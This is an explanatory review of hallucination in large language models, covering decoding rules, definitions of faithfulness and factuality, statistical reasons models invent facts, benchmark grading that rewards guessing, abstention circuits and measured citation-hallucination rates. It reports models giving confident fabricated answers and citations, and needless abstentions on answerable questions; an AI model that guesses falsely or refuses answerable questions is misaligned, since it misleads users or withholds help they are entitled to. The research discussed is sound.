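# Hallucination in large language models: keeping answers faithful to a source without making them stilted

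## What hallucination, faithfulness and expressiveness mean

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. It learns from what people have written, so it can produce a fluent statement that nothing in its training or instructions supports. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. A common remedy is to give the model a source text, called the passage, and ask it to answer from that. This helps, but models still depart from the passage, and methods that keep answers closer to the passage tend to make models repeat its wording.

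*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (Yang, Si and Lin, 2025) includes a case study that shows both problems in one dialogue. A user chatting about Madonna asks for some of her most famous songs. The source passage is a single sentence that names her albums *Like a Virgin* (1984), *True Blue* (1986), *Ray of Light* (1998) and *Confessions on a Dance Floor* (2005). The researchers compared several decoding methods, which are rules for turning a model's predictions into text.

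Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, named "Material Girl", "American Pie", "Like a Virgin" and "Ray of Light". The first two titles are not in the passage. Context-aware decoding (CAD), which boosts words that the passage makes more likely, repeated the passage almost word for word, including the Grammy awards, without adapting it to the question. Collaborative decoding (CoDe), the researchers' own method, blends predictions made with and without the passage. It replied that she has had many, listed the four titles, correctly labelled them as albums, and asked which song the user likes most.

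Yang and colleagues fault the greedy answer for confusing songs with albums and for treating a cover version as Madonna's own work. This is debatable, because Madonna did record "American Pie", the answer does not claim that she wrote it, and "Like a Virgin" and "Ray of Light" are songs as well as albums. The greedy answer is therefore largely true, although the passage does not support half of it. Truth and support from the source are separate properties, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating them as the same. The CoDe answer also has a weakness, since the user wanted songs and got albums. Another of the paper's dialogues contains a clearer invention. The passage lists two teams for Michael Jordan, but the model, using a randomised decoding rule, wrote that he had played for several.

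### How a model picks its next word

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, drawn from a vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, its probability is

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

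where the sum runs over every token u. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, points out that no term in the training objective refers to the world. A high probability means that a continuation is typical of the text the model learned from, but the continuation may still be incorrect.

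The probabilities also don't determine which token to write. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Tokens* that this is short-sighted, because it can miss a very probable word that comes after a less probable one. Beam search looks further ahead by extending several partial texts at once and keeping the most probable, but this can make open-ended writing worse. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue a story about unicorns with beam search, and the model kept repeating the name of a Mexican university.

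Another method is to draw the next token at random according to its probability, which produced gibberish in the same experiment. Holtzman and colleagues blame the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together hold a noticeable share of the probability. In Aboulalaâ's example, the tail holds 3 per cent of the probability at each step, so the chance of writing 500 tokens without drawing from it is 0.97 to the power 500, or about one in four million. One bad token can spoil the rest of the text, because the model bases each new token on everything it has already written.

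Most practical sampling therefore cuts off the tail of the distribution. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability is at least a threshold p, often 0.9. Both methods rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one. In the three-token example, top-k with k = 2 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 both keep the first two tokens. If the three logits were equal, top-k would still drop one token arbitrarily, while nucleus sampling would keep all three. Samplers can also divide the logits by a number, called the temperature, before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first token's share from 67 to 87 per cent, and temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution.

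Randomness in choosing the next word does little harm when that word is an adjective with several good substitutes, but it does more when the word is a date, because the second most likely date is usually wrong.

### Predictions with and without a passage

Retrieval-augmented generation is the usual way to supply a passage. A search component finds text relevant to the user's question in a collection of documents and adds it to the prompt. The model's weights, which hold its parametric knowledge (what it learned in training), don't change. Yang and colleagues use a typical prompt, which instructs the model to continue a chat in no more than 50 words and stay faithful to the given knowledge, then gives three worked examples, the current dialogue and a slot for the passage. The model conditions on the passage as it does on the rest of the prompt, and nothing in the mechanism forces the answer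 to agree with it. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues skip the search step and use passages selected by human annotators, which they assume are the best available.

Because the passage is part of the prompt, one can delete it and run the same model again. This gives two predictions for every token, one with the passage and one without, both conditioned on the dialogue and the answer so far. Comparing them shows how the passage changes the prediction for that token.

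Suppose a user asks when *True Blue* came out and each year is a single token. The figures below are made up.

| Next token | Without passage | With passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1985 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1986 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 1987 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 1.50 bits | 0.57 bits |

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, so the without-passage column gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. Entropy would be 0 if the model put all its probability on one year, and about 1.58 bits if it split the probability evenly over the three years. The passage reduces entropy to 0.57 bits, so it has made the model much more certain. Entropy doesn't measure accuracy, however, so a model that put 0.90 on 1985 would also have an entropy of 0.57 bits.

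Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two predictions are. To compute it, we first average the predictions token by token, which here gives 0.275, 0.575 and 0.15. We then take the entropy of that average, 1.38 bits, and subtract the mean of the two original entropies, 1.03 bits, to get 0.35 bits. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no token in common, and the order of the two makes no difference. The older Kullback-Leibler divergence changes when the predictions swap places, and it can be infinite if one of them gives zero probability to a token that the other allows.

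A large divergence shows that the passage changed the model's prediction. The model may not have learned the answer beforehand, or it may have memorised a different one (a knowledge conflict). The divergence alone does not distinguish these cases or show which prediction is right.

### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

The word "hallucination" has shifted in meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers applied it to anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. Once models were answering questions without a source document, many people began using it for any fluent but false statement.

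Liu and colleagues consider a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where he lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, though someone who works on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues argue that every such verdict depends on a reference world, meaning whatever the evaluator takes as the truth, and on a rule for resolving disagreements between sources. They define a hallucination as output containing at least one claim that is false by those standards, so claims of unknown status do not count. This is more lenient than the summarisation tradition. If the album sentence is the sole authority, "Material Girl" is a hallucination in the older usage but only unverifiable under their definition.

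When a model has both a passage and a memory to draw on, a hallucination is a fluent claim that neither the passage nor the model's reliable knowledge supports. By this definition, "Material Girl" is not a hallucination if the model reliably knows the song, even though it departs from the passage. The standard terms for departures from a source are intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which the source can neither confirm nor refute. The meaning of "extrinsic" varies between papers. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), for example, uses it for failures of the model's own knowledge.

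Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) define faithfulness more precisely in *FaithDial*, a collection of dialogues in which each reply should be based on a given passage from Wikipedia. If K is the set of statements in the passage, an answer y is faithful if some non-empty subset of K entails y, meaning that y cannot be false while every statement in that subset is true. Yang and colleagues adopt this definition and add a parallel one for factuality, under which y is factual if some non-empty subset of world knowledge entails it.

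Entailment is a stricter standard than the description of faithfulness in the main text of Yang and colleagues' paper, which is consistency with the passage without contradictions. In the Madonna dialogue, "Material Girl" does not contradict the album sentence, so it meets the looser standard, but the sentence does not entail it. Taken literally, the entailment standard also rules out CoDe's reply, because a list of albums does not entail that Madonna has had many famous songs.

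In practice, factuality and faithfulness differ in what a checker needs. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes factuality as requiring an external authority on the truth. Checking faithfulness requires only the answer and the evidence the model was supposed to use.

It would be convenient if the easier check settled the harder one, and Yang and colleagues offer a proof that it does. Their theorem is that every faithful answer is factual, while a factual answer need not be faithful. The first half goes as follows:

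1. If y is faithful, some subset of the passage entails it.
2. The passage is a proper subset of world knowledge.
3. So the subset that entails y is also a subset of world knowledge, and y is factual.

The whole argument depends on step 2, which assumes that the passage is true. *The Map of Misbelief* has a counterexample in which the passage gives Google's founding year as 2001. The answer 2001 is then faithful but wrong, while the correct answer, 1998, is unfaithful. Counting every passage as part of world knowledge would not save the theorem, because world knowledge would then contain both years. A contradictory set of statements entails every statement, so every answer would count as factual.

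The second half of the theorem is correct, but the published proof of it has a gap. The proof assumes that if facts outside the passage entail an answer, the passage cannot entail it too, when in fact both can. A single counterexample proves the second half without that assumption. "Material Girl" is a Madonna song, but the album sentence does not entail this.

So the theorem holds for passages that are true. Assuming this is reasonable in experiments with snippets that annotators picked from Wikipedia, but much riskier in a system that retrieves whatever a search returns. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), an overlapping team, had published the same theorem a year earlier in *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*. They stress that faithfulness is only one means to factuality, and that a model should be free to use correct parametric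 knowledge that the passage lacks. On that view, there was little wrong with the greedy answer about Madonna.

### Expressiveness

An answer can be faithful and still be a poor reply, as CAD's recital of the album sentence was. Yang and colleagues use "expressiveness" for what it lacked, and divide it into three parts:

- **Responding to the user.** The answer takes up what the person said and keeps the conversation going, instead of only delivering information.
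- **Integrating knowledge naturally.** It picks out the relevant part of the passage and puts it in its own words.
- **Varying the language.** It avoids stock formulas and does not phrase every reply alike.

CAD's answer fails on the first two. The third is hard to judge from a single reply, because a model can sound lively in one reply but open every conversation the same way.

The idea goes back to FaithDial, in which Dziri and colleagues set three rules for a dialogue assistant. It should give only information that it can attribute to the passage, phrase it conversationally, and admit ignorance when the passage does not contain the answer, while still moving the conversation forward. The researchers hired workers to rewrite existing replies to follow these rules and forbade them to copy segments of the passage. In one dialogue, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the assistant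 surfs, and the passage defines surfing. The human who wrote the original reply claimed to love riding waves. In the rewritten reply, the assistant explains that a bot cannot surf, sympathises about the sharks and then works in the definition.

Strictly, the passage does not entail the sympathy or the remark about being a bot, and entailment does not apply to a question such as "Which song do you like the most?" because it is neither true nor false. Annotators evidently apply the test only to the informative part of a reply. On that reading, an answer can be both faithful and expressive, and the rewritten dialogues suggest that people can write such answers. In the original collection, 98.9 per cent of the faithful replies only conveyed information. In FaithDial, the rewritten collection, workers judged 94.4 per cent of a sample of 500 replies to be faithful, and Dziri and colleagues found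 that 35.5 per cent of the faithful ones combined information with follow-up questions.

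## Why models invent facts when they have no source

Without a source passage, a model can answer only from its parametric knowledge, and it often answers even when that knowledge is insufficient. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different date on each of three attempts, and none was in the right season. They also asked three popular models for the title of his dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

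Their explanation has two parts. Pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, would produce such errors even if every sentence in that text were true. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, could remove many of these errors, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

### Errors from learning true text

Suppose a model's training text contains only true statements. Kalai and colleagues divide the plausible statements in some domain into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They compare writing valid statements with the seemingly easier task of classifying a given statement as valid or not. Half of the test statements come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random.

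Any language model can serve as the classifier. One looks up the probability that the model gives to a statement, accepts the statement if this exceeds 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The two error rates then obey

err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_class is the classifier's error rate. The ratio |V|/|E| is tiny when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, compares two totals for the accepted statements: the probability that the model gives them and the probability that they have in the training distribution. It is a measure of miscalibration. The proof is short:

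1. Half of the test statements are valid and half are errors, so twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of errors it accepts plus the share of valid statements it rejects.
2. The model gives every accepted error a probability above 1/|E|. If the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the model therefore writes one of them at least a tenth of the time.
3. The share of valid statements that the classifier rejects differs by δ from the probability that the model gives to all rejected statements. Some of that probability belongs to errors. The rest belongs to valid statements with at most 1/|E| each, so together they hold at most |V|/|E|.
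4. Steps 2 and 3 between them cover every error the model can write. Twice the classifier's error rate is therefore at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges to the bound.

A calibrated model that rarely wrote errors could also be used to accurately classify text as valid or invalid, so generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it. Where no classifier can reliably tell valid text from errors, a calibrated model must make errors.

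Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the training loss as you scale the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down together. If the slope were not zero, this simple adjustment would lower the loss, and training would normally make it.

The bound can be illustrated with a person whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text, assuming the text always answers birthday questions with a date. There are 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every answer. It correctly rejects all the errors but also rejects both valid answers, which makes its error rate 50 per cent. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 2/364, or 99.5 per cent, and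 the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent.

How often a model meets such questions depends on how many facts its training text lacks, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and colleagues borrow an estimator from Alan Turing, which uses the share of observations that occurred exactly once. Imagine a text with ten statements of birthdays, four about Einstein, four about Marie Curie and one each about two obscure people. Two of the ten are singletons, so there is roughly a 20 per cent chance that the next birthday from the same source belongs to somebody new. For facts with no pattern behind them, the error rate then satisfies, with at least 99 per cent probability,

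err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training statements and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, 100 million statements and δ at zero, the bound is 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18 per cent. A companion result guarantees that some calibrated algorithm gets down to about 20.1 per cent, so the bound is fairly tight here. With only 10,000 statements the third term alone is 0.90, and the bound drops below zero and is useless.

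The bound uses singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, to estimate how many facts are missing from the data altogether. It would still hold if a model recalled every singleton correctly, so it doesn't imply that models get singletons wrong.

A model can also make errors because it is too weak to represent a pattern in its training text. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, cannot tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end in "her mind" or "his mind". If half the prompts start with "She" and half with "He", it is wrong at least half the time. Kalai and colleagues put letter counting in the same category. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found one. Counting the letters is hard partly because the model receives the word as tokens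 such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as letters.

The bound applies only to calibrated models, so post-training can escape it by giving up calibration. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have only been pretrained.

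In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) conclude instead that no computable model can avoid hallucination. Their main proof takes any list of models that a program could generate and defines the truth so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second model on the second input, and so on. The two results are compatible because this proof counts any output other than the designated answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The proof also relies on a truth defined specifically to contradict the listed models, so it implies little about ordinary facts such as birthdays.

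Mohsin and colleagues add a theorem that every model fails on infinitely many inputs, but the published proof contains a mistake. It pairs input k with model k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so the proof again establishes only one error per model. Pairing each model with infinitely many inputs would fix it.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could in principle make a model behave more like the cautious database. Kalai and colleagues think the main obstacle is how developers score benchmarks, the standard tests on which they compete. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy even when p = 1/365.

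In a review of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but the scale's wording suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, one model abstains and the other guesses, with a one in five chance of being right each time. The guessing model averages 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones, so it ranks first, even though the other model gives no wrong answers.

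The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and put the penalty in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t.

| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
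| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Abstaining scores 0 in every column, so a model should answer only where the figure is positive. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example falls from 76 points to 52, while the model that abstains stays at 70.

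School exams have used such penalties for decades, and so have some earlier hallucination tests. The new elements are stating the threshold openly and changing the mainstream benchmarks instead of adding more specialised ones. Kalai and colleagues compare hallucination with the habit of starting replies with "Certainly". One dedicated test can fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But abstaining lowers scores on nearly all of them, so a handful of hallucination tests cannot outweigh the rest.

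The arithmetic is sound, but it describes an ideal test-taker that maximises its score. The 2025 paper argues that benchmark scoring leads real models to guess, without measuring how much of their guessing it causes. Developers can evidently reduce hallucination under the old grading. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, describes GPT-5 as hallucinating significantly less, especially when reasoning, though it still does so. The choice of threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty for a mistake would match the harm it does, which differs between a quiz and a prescription, but Kalai's team considers this impractical and proposes explicit thresholds instead.

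*Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"* describes the code for a later experiment on whether models respond to such instructions. The code asks four frontier models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, under different instructions about abstaining. If a model follows explicit thresholds, the share of wrong answers among those it gives should fall as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and it can be tested without asking the model for a numerical confidence.

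### Inside the model

The statistical argument treats the model as a black box. Other researchers have looked for the parts of the network that influence whether it outputs an answer or "I don't know".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku through its features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. Some features are active by default and push the model to say that it can't answer. Features for known entities, such as famous people, suppress these default features, so the model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. The default features stay active for the invented name Michael Batkin, and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model made up an answer. This is direct evidence that activating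 these features can make the model invent facts, but it comes from a few prompts in one model, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in general.

This mechanism might explain a finding from Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026). *HalluHard* asked models about obscure artworks and little-cited research papers, then asked the same questions about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has left no trace in the training text, while an obscure one has left just enough to make a guess worthwhile. The obscure title may also be familiar enough to suppress the default refusal even when the model has learned no facts about it. This connection to the refusal mechanism is conjecture, because the experiment did not examine the models' internal workings.

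In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) report numbers for a wider range of models. The ten models have 3 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The three question sets mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some of the unanswerable ones have no definite answer, and others come with documents that lack the necessary information.

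The commit-abstain margin is measured just before the model writes its first token. It is the highest logit among tokens that begin an ordinary answer, minus the highest among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Insufficient evidence". A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6 per cent of cases.

The margin helps distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question has the higher margin about 81 per cent of the time. But the margin was still positive for many unanswerable questions, from 11 per cent in Qwen 9B to 41 per cent in Gemma 4B.

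The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process each token separately. Nguyen and colleagues used this to trace the margin to particular components. They froze the model's weights and gave each component an adjustable gate, from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They then tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate toward open in one run and toward closed in another.

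Most gates opened or closed according to the pressure on them. The exceptions, a median of 5.2 per cent of components, make up the commit-abstain circuit. Nguyen and colleagues call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. The commitment-promoting components are generally in earlier layers. On this account, the push to answer builds up first, and the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

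Amplifying the components supports this. Moderately amplifying the abstention-promoting components cut the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but raised the rate of needless abstentions from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components raised the rate of answers to unanswerable questions to 41.8 per cent and cut needless abstentions to 21.0 per cent. Amplifying them to ten times their normal strength almost eliminated needless abstentions, but many unsupported answers remained even when the abstention-promoting components were amplified a thousandfold.

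Removing components gives less consistent results. When the abstention-promoting components were removed, models switched from abstaining to answering in 17.1 per cent of cases and the other way in 7.8 per cent, as expected. When the commitment-promoting components were removed, models switched to answering in 31.7 per cent of cases and to abstaining in only 3.4 per cent, although this removal should have made them more cautious.

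The gating procedure may explain this, because it favours keeping a component open if the component contributes more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, whether it raises or lowers the margin overall. A component that strongly lowers the margin on unanswerable questions would therefore count as commitment-promoting, and removing it would produce more answers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these components maintain the distinction between the two kinds of question. I trust that description more than the label "commitment-promoting", and it makes the account of early commitment and late correction less certain.

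The circuit is useful even if the labels are unreliable. A small network trained on its activity chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4 per cent of the time, against 69.2 per cent for the sign of the margin alone. It also reduced needless abstentions from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. The choice of components matters, since the same kind of network trained on random components outside the circuit scored 69.4 per cent. The best rival detector, HaMI, came close, averaging 79.2 per cent.

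All of this concerns unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, such as the date of Kalai's birthday.

### How often models fabricate

Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models, without searching the web, have rates as low as about 1 per cent on LongFact, a benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics. They built HalluHard to be much harder. Each of its 950 conversations opens with a question on legal cases, research, medical guidelines or programming, and a second model then asks two follow-up questions.

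Models must cite a source for their factual claims. An automated judge takes individual claims from the answers, finds the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. It checks whether each source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Programming answers rarely have citations, so the judge instead marks a whole answer as hallucinated if its code installs, imports or calls something that does not exist.

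These are the hallucination rates, in per cent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search:

| Domain | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
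| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search lowered both averages a good deal, but it made GPT-5.2 Thinking slightly worse on legal cases and Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming. Smaller models did worst, with GPT-5-nano averaging 85.1 per cent without search. These figures are from the start of 2026, and newer models have since replaced all of the ones tested.

A true claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, so the results also don't mean that most of what these models write is false. Models without search had to produce their citations from memory. On about 120 claims from ten research answers, the judge's verdicts on whether a source supported the claim matched the human consensus 87.9 per cent of the time, while the two human annotators agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent. I read the results as good evidence that unsupported citations are common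 on hard questions, and as weaker evidence about the exact rate.

Extra reasoning helped unevenly. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4 per cent with reasoning off to 28.8 per cent at the low setting, then rose to 33.5 per cent at medium and fell to 25.7 per cent at high. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45 per cent at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models reasoning harder write longer answers with more claims and references, so they have more chances to be wrong. Within a conversation, between 3 and 20 per cent of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared in later ones.

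Web search mostly fixes invented sources. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2 Thinking and from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell by a smaller proportion, from 73.8 to 51.6 per cent and from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. In one case, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but stated that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when its questions must have answers that do not change over time. Fan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the models being unable to open PDFs from the links they retrieved, since many papers are available mainly in that format.

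## Why models depart from a passage they were given

A model can have the right document in its prompt and still answer unfaithfully in three main ways. For example, a passage might list Madonna's albums with the release date of *True Blue* changed from 1986 to 1990. If a model asked for that date answers 1986, it is relying on its memory instead of the passage. If it adds sales figures, it is supplying detail the passage does not support. If it answers 1998, it has misread the passage, because that is the date of *Ray of Light*.

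Making a model rely more on the passage may stop it from answering 1986, but it does little to help a model that already relies on the passage and picks the wrong year.

### Setting memory against the prompt

Natural Questions is a collection of real Google queries with passages that answer them. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, turned it into a test of knowledge conflicts that later papers call NQ-Swap. Their program works in three steps:

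1. It picks out questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place.
2. It draws another answer of the same type at random from the dataset.
3. It replaces every mention of the original answer in the passage with the new one, which now counts as correct.

For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, the altered passage says that the country declared war on Taiwan. A model that answers "Germany" must be answering from memory, because the passage no longer mentions Germany.

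Longpre and colleagues tested only questions the model had answered correctly from the original passage. Their memorisation ratio is the number of original answers divided by the total of original and new answers. If a model gives the original answer to 20 questions, the new one to 50 and something else to 30, the ratio is 20/70, or 29 per cent. Their T5 model, trained on Natural Questions, rarely gave the new answer more than half the time.

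The ratio leaves out the "something else" answers, which can also be unfaithful. Of 40 that the researchers sampled, 19 appeared nowhere in the passage and 7 were unrelated phrases from it. When a passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Most of the rest reworded one of the two expected answers or gave another answer that the passage supported. So a swapped fact can lead a model to invent an answer or misread the passage, as well as to recall an answer from training.

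Some of a model's errors on NQ-Swap also come from imperfect swaps, since human readers found the expected answer in 82 per cent of the altered passages, compared with 91 per cent of the originals.

MemoTrap, which Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu released in 2023, uses no passage. A typical prompt is an instruction to write a quotation that ends in the word "heavy", followed by the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The instruction rules out the familiar ending, "fonder". The required word is in the prompt and no fact is in dispute, so a failure can't be due to missing information or to reasonable doubt about a false claim. MemoTrap therefore isolates the pull of memorised wording from the conflict between memorised and written facts that NQ-Swap tests.

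### When memory wins

Larger models tend to rely more on memory. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, the memorisation ratio for questions whose answers had appeared in training rose from under 15 per cent for a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50 per cent for one with 11 billion. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) found the same tendency across 31 models, using prompts that contain a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, followed by a question about it.

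This is partly because larger models have learned more facts. The smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a conflicting statement in the prompt, so they had no learned answer that could conflict with the prompt. Capitals are a fairer comparison, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could usually name them. Size still correlated with reliance on memory there, but more weakly, at 0.48.

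How a passage is written also affects whether models follow it. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-line falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it, all 31 models assigned a higher probability to the false answer, with a median rise of 19 percentage points. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which models followed fluent false passages 96 per cent of the time, and suggests that a crude entity swap signals an error. A passage about a war with Taiwan in 1917 looks like a mistake, and a model that ignores it is arguably sensible. NQ-Swap may therefore exaggerate how often models would reject a well-written passage.

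In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called ConflictKG. They change one fact in a knowledge base and have a language model write a coherent passage around it. In a manual check of 200 items, over 99 per cent were relevant, contained a valid conflict and matched the underlying facts.

Even a passage that doesn't contradict a correct answer can stop a model from giving that answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues of models that could answer questions correctly on their own. When the prompt included a passage, even an irrelevant one, the models stopped giving the correct answer in over 60 per cent of cases.

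All these rates depend on details of the prompt that should not matter. Rewording the question without changing the false statement shifted Qwen3-14B's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question. This raised Pythia-2.8B's share of false answers from 29 to 93 per cent, but the same kind of filler lowered the share by up to 39 points in some Ministral models. A rate measured with one prompt is therefore unlikely to hold for others.

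### Heads that copy and layers that recall

Attention heads can bring information from the passage to the position where the model is predicting the next token. The MLP sublayers hold much of what the model learned in training. Both add their output to a running sum called the residual stream, from which the final layer computes the logits. A common explanation of unfaithful answers is that the passage contributes too little to this sum and the model's learned knowledge contributes too much.

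Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the attention heads that copy from a given text. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if the model wrote a token from the needle while that head's strongest attention was on the same token in the text. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies nine of ten tokens scores 0.9. They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model and called any head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head.

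Only about 3 to 6 per cent of attention heads qualified as retrieval heads in each model family tested. Masking the top 50 lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while masking random heads lowered scores much less. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. With some retrieval heads masked, a model's answer could include the sandwich but leave out the park. With more of them masked, the answer was still fluent but recommended going to the beach.

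The models also made errors without any masking. Sometimes the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. When the models invented an answer, these heads mostly attended to the first token of the input, which carries little information.

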